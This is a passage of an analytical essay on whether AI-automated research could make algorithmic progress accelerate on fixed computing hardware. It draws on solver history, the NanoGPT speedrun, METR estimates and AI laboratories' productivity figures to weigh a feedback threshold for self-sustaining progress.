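Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power. One reply is that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have bigger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Christiano raised the same uncertainty about chess engines.

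Solvers' results can also be scored exactly. A program can check whether values satisfy a formula, and a game of chess has a definite result. In machine learning, it is easy to measure how well a model predicts text, but much harder to measure how useful the model is. Automated research should work best where a computer can score the result, so solvers probably make automated research look easier than it would be in much of machine learning. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI systems are more likely to accelerate progress on tasks that are easy to verify than on broader abilities.

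The NanoGPT speedrun is one part of machine learning that does resemble solver development. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from interviews that a 1 percent speedup takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. The true total could be quite different, because METR calls its estimate very uncertain and early improvements may have been easier.

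AI systems have added little to this record so far. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues say agents found some speedups cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People got more out of additional spending than the agents did.

Because few people develop solvers, estimates of returns from these cases could be too high or too low for machine learning. In a small field, good ideas can go unused for decades, as Gomory's cuts did, and later researchers can pick them up with little effort. Machine learning has far more researchers and probably fewer neglected ideas, so its returns may be lower. But research input can grow very quickly in percentage terms when a field starts with few people, which lowers the estimate of r. The solver records don't show what would happen if the number of researchers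 suddenly rose a hundredfold.

The hardware used for each solver experiment grew little, while the computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. This is a reason to use the solver cases, since they show that software can keep improving without ever-larger experiments. In machine learning, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

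### What AI laboratories report

AI laboratories already use their own models heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite several of its figures. Code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, the Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

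These are the companies' own figures, and more code does not necessarily mean more efficient algorithms. The OpenAI figure also shows that automated research uses computing power that could otherwise go to experiments.

Two of the economists behind the Cunningham paper explain in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they want to know whether AI progress will accelerate. Their paper gives a rough test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency adds the same. If g is the proportional increase in research output from each additional point, progress accelerates on its own when

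r × g × 6.5 > 1,

where 6.5 is the number of points gained when computing grows 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). With r = 1, each point would have to raise research output by about 15 percent.

The best available estimate is that each point the models gain raises productivity by about 9 percent. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the fourfold increase works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, though they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

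That conclusion depends on r. With the fastest published estimate of efficiency growth, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, which the reported gain exceeds. With r = 0.8, the threshold would be about 19 percent. Both r and the productivity gain are too uncertain to settle whether the gain exceeds the threshold.

### Whether the solver cases transfer

The best argument for applying the solver cases to machine learning is that they come closest to holding hardware fixed, while machine learning has no long period of constant computing power to study. SAT solvers kept getting better on identical processors, and the NanoGPT speedrun shows that many small changes can also greatly speed up neural network training. If most future gains are like these, a larger staff of human or AI researchers could find them by running many small experiments on existing chips.

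The best argument against the view that machine learning could keep progressing without more computing is that even solver developers came to need a lot of it for tests. Their work is easier to test in almost every way, since the tests are short, the results are easy to score, and most improvements show up on a single machine. In language-model training, the largest known gain came from a change that has a much smaller effect in small experiments. Laboratories that could not add computing might miss the next such change, or find it and be unable to benefit from it.

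The second argument is stronger when forecasting an explosion with r from chess or SAT in a model of AI research. Those estimates come from other inputs, and small changes in the data can move them across the threshold of 1. The first argument is enough to support the weaker claim that AI software would keep improving for some time on fixed hardware.

One way to decide between these possibilities is to measure how much more efficient large models become when a laboratory greatly expands its research staff but not its computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps using AI systems as the extra labour to save money. If solvers are a good guide, teams with ten times the labour should make nearly as much progress as teams with ten times the labour and computing, and their improvements should still work on the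 largest models. If computing is the bottleneck, the extra labour should add little, or its benefits should shrink as the models grow. Ordinary company records can't easily separate the effects of labour and computing because both have grown quickly at the same time, with staff at leading laboratories growing two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.
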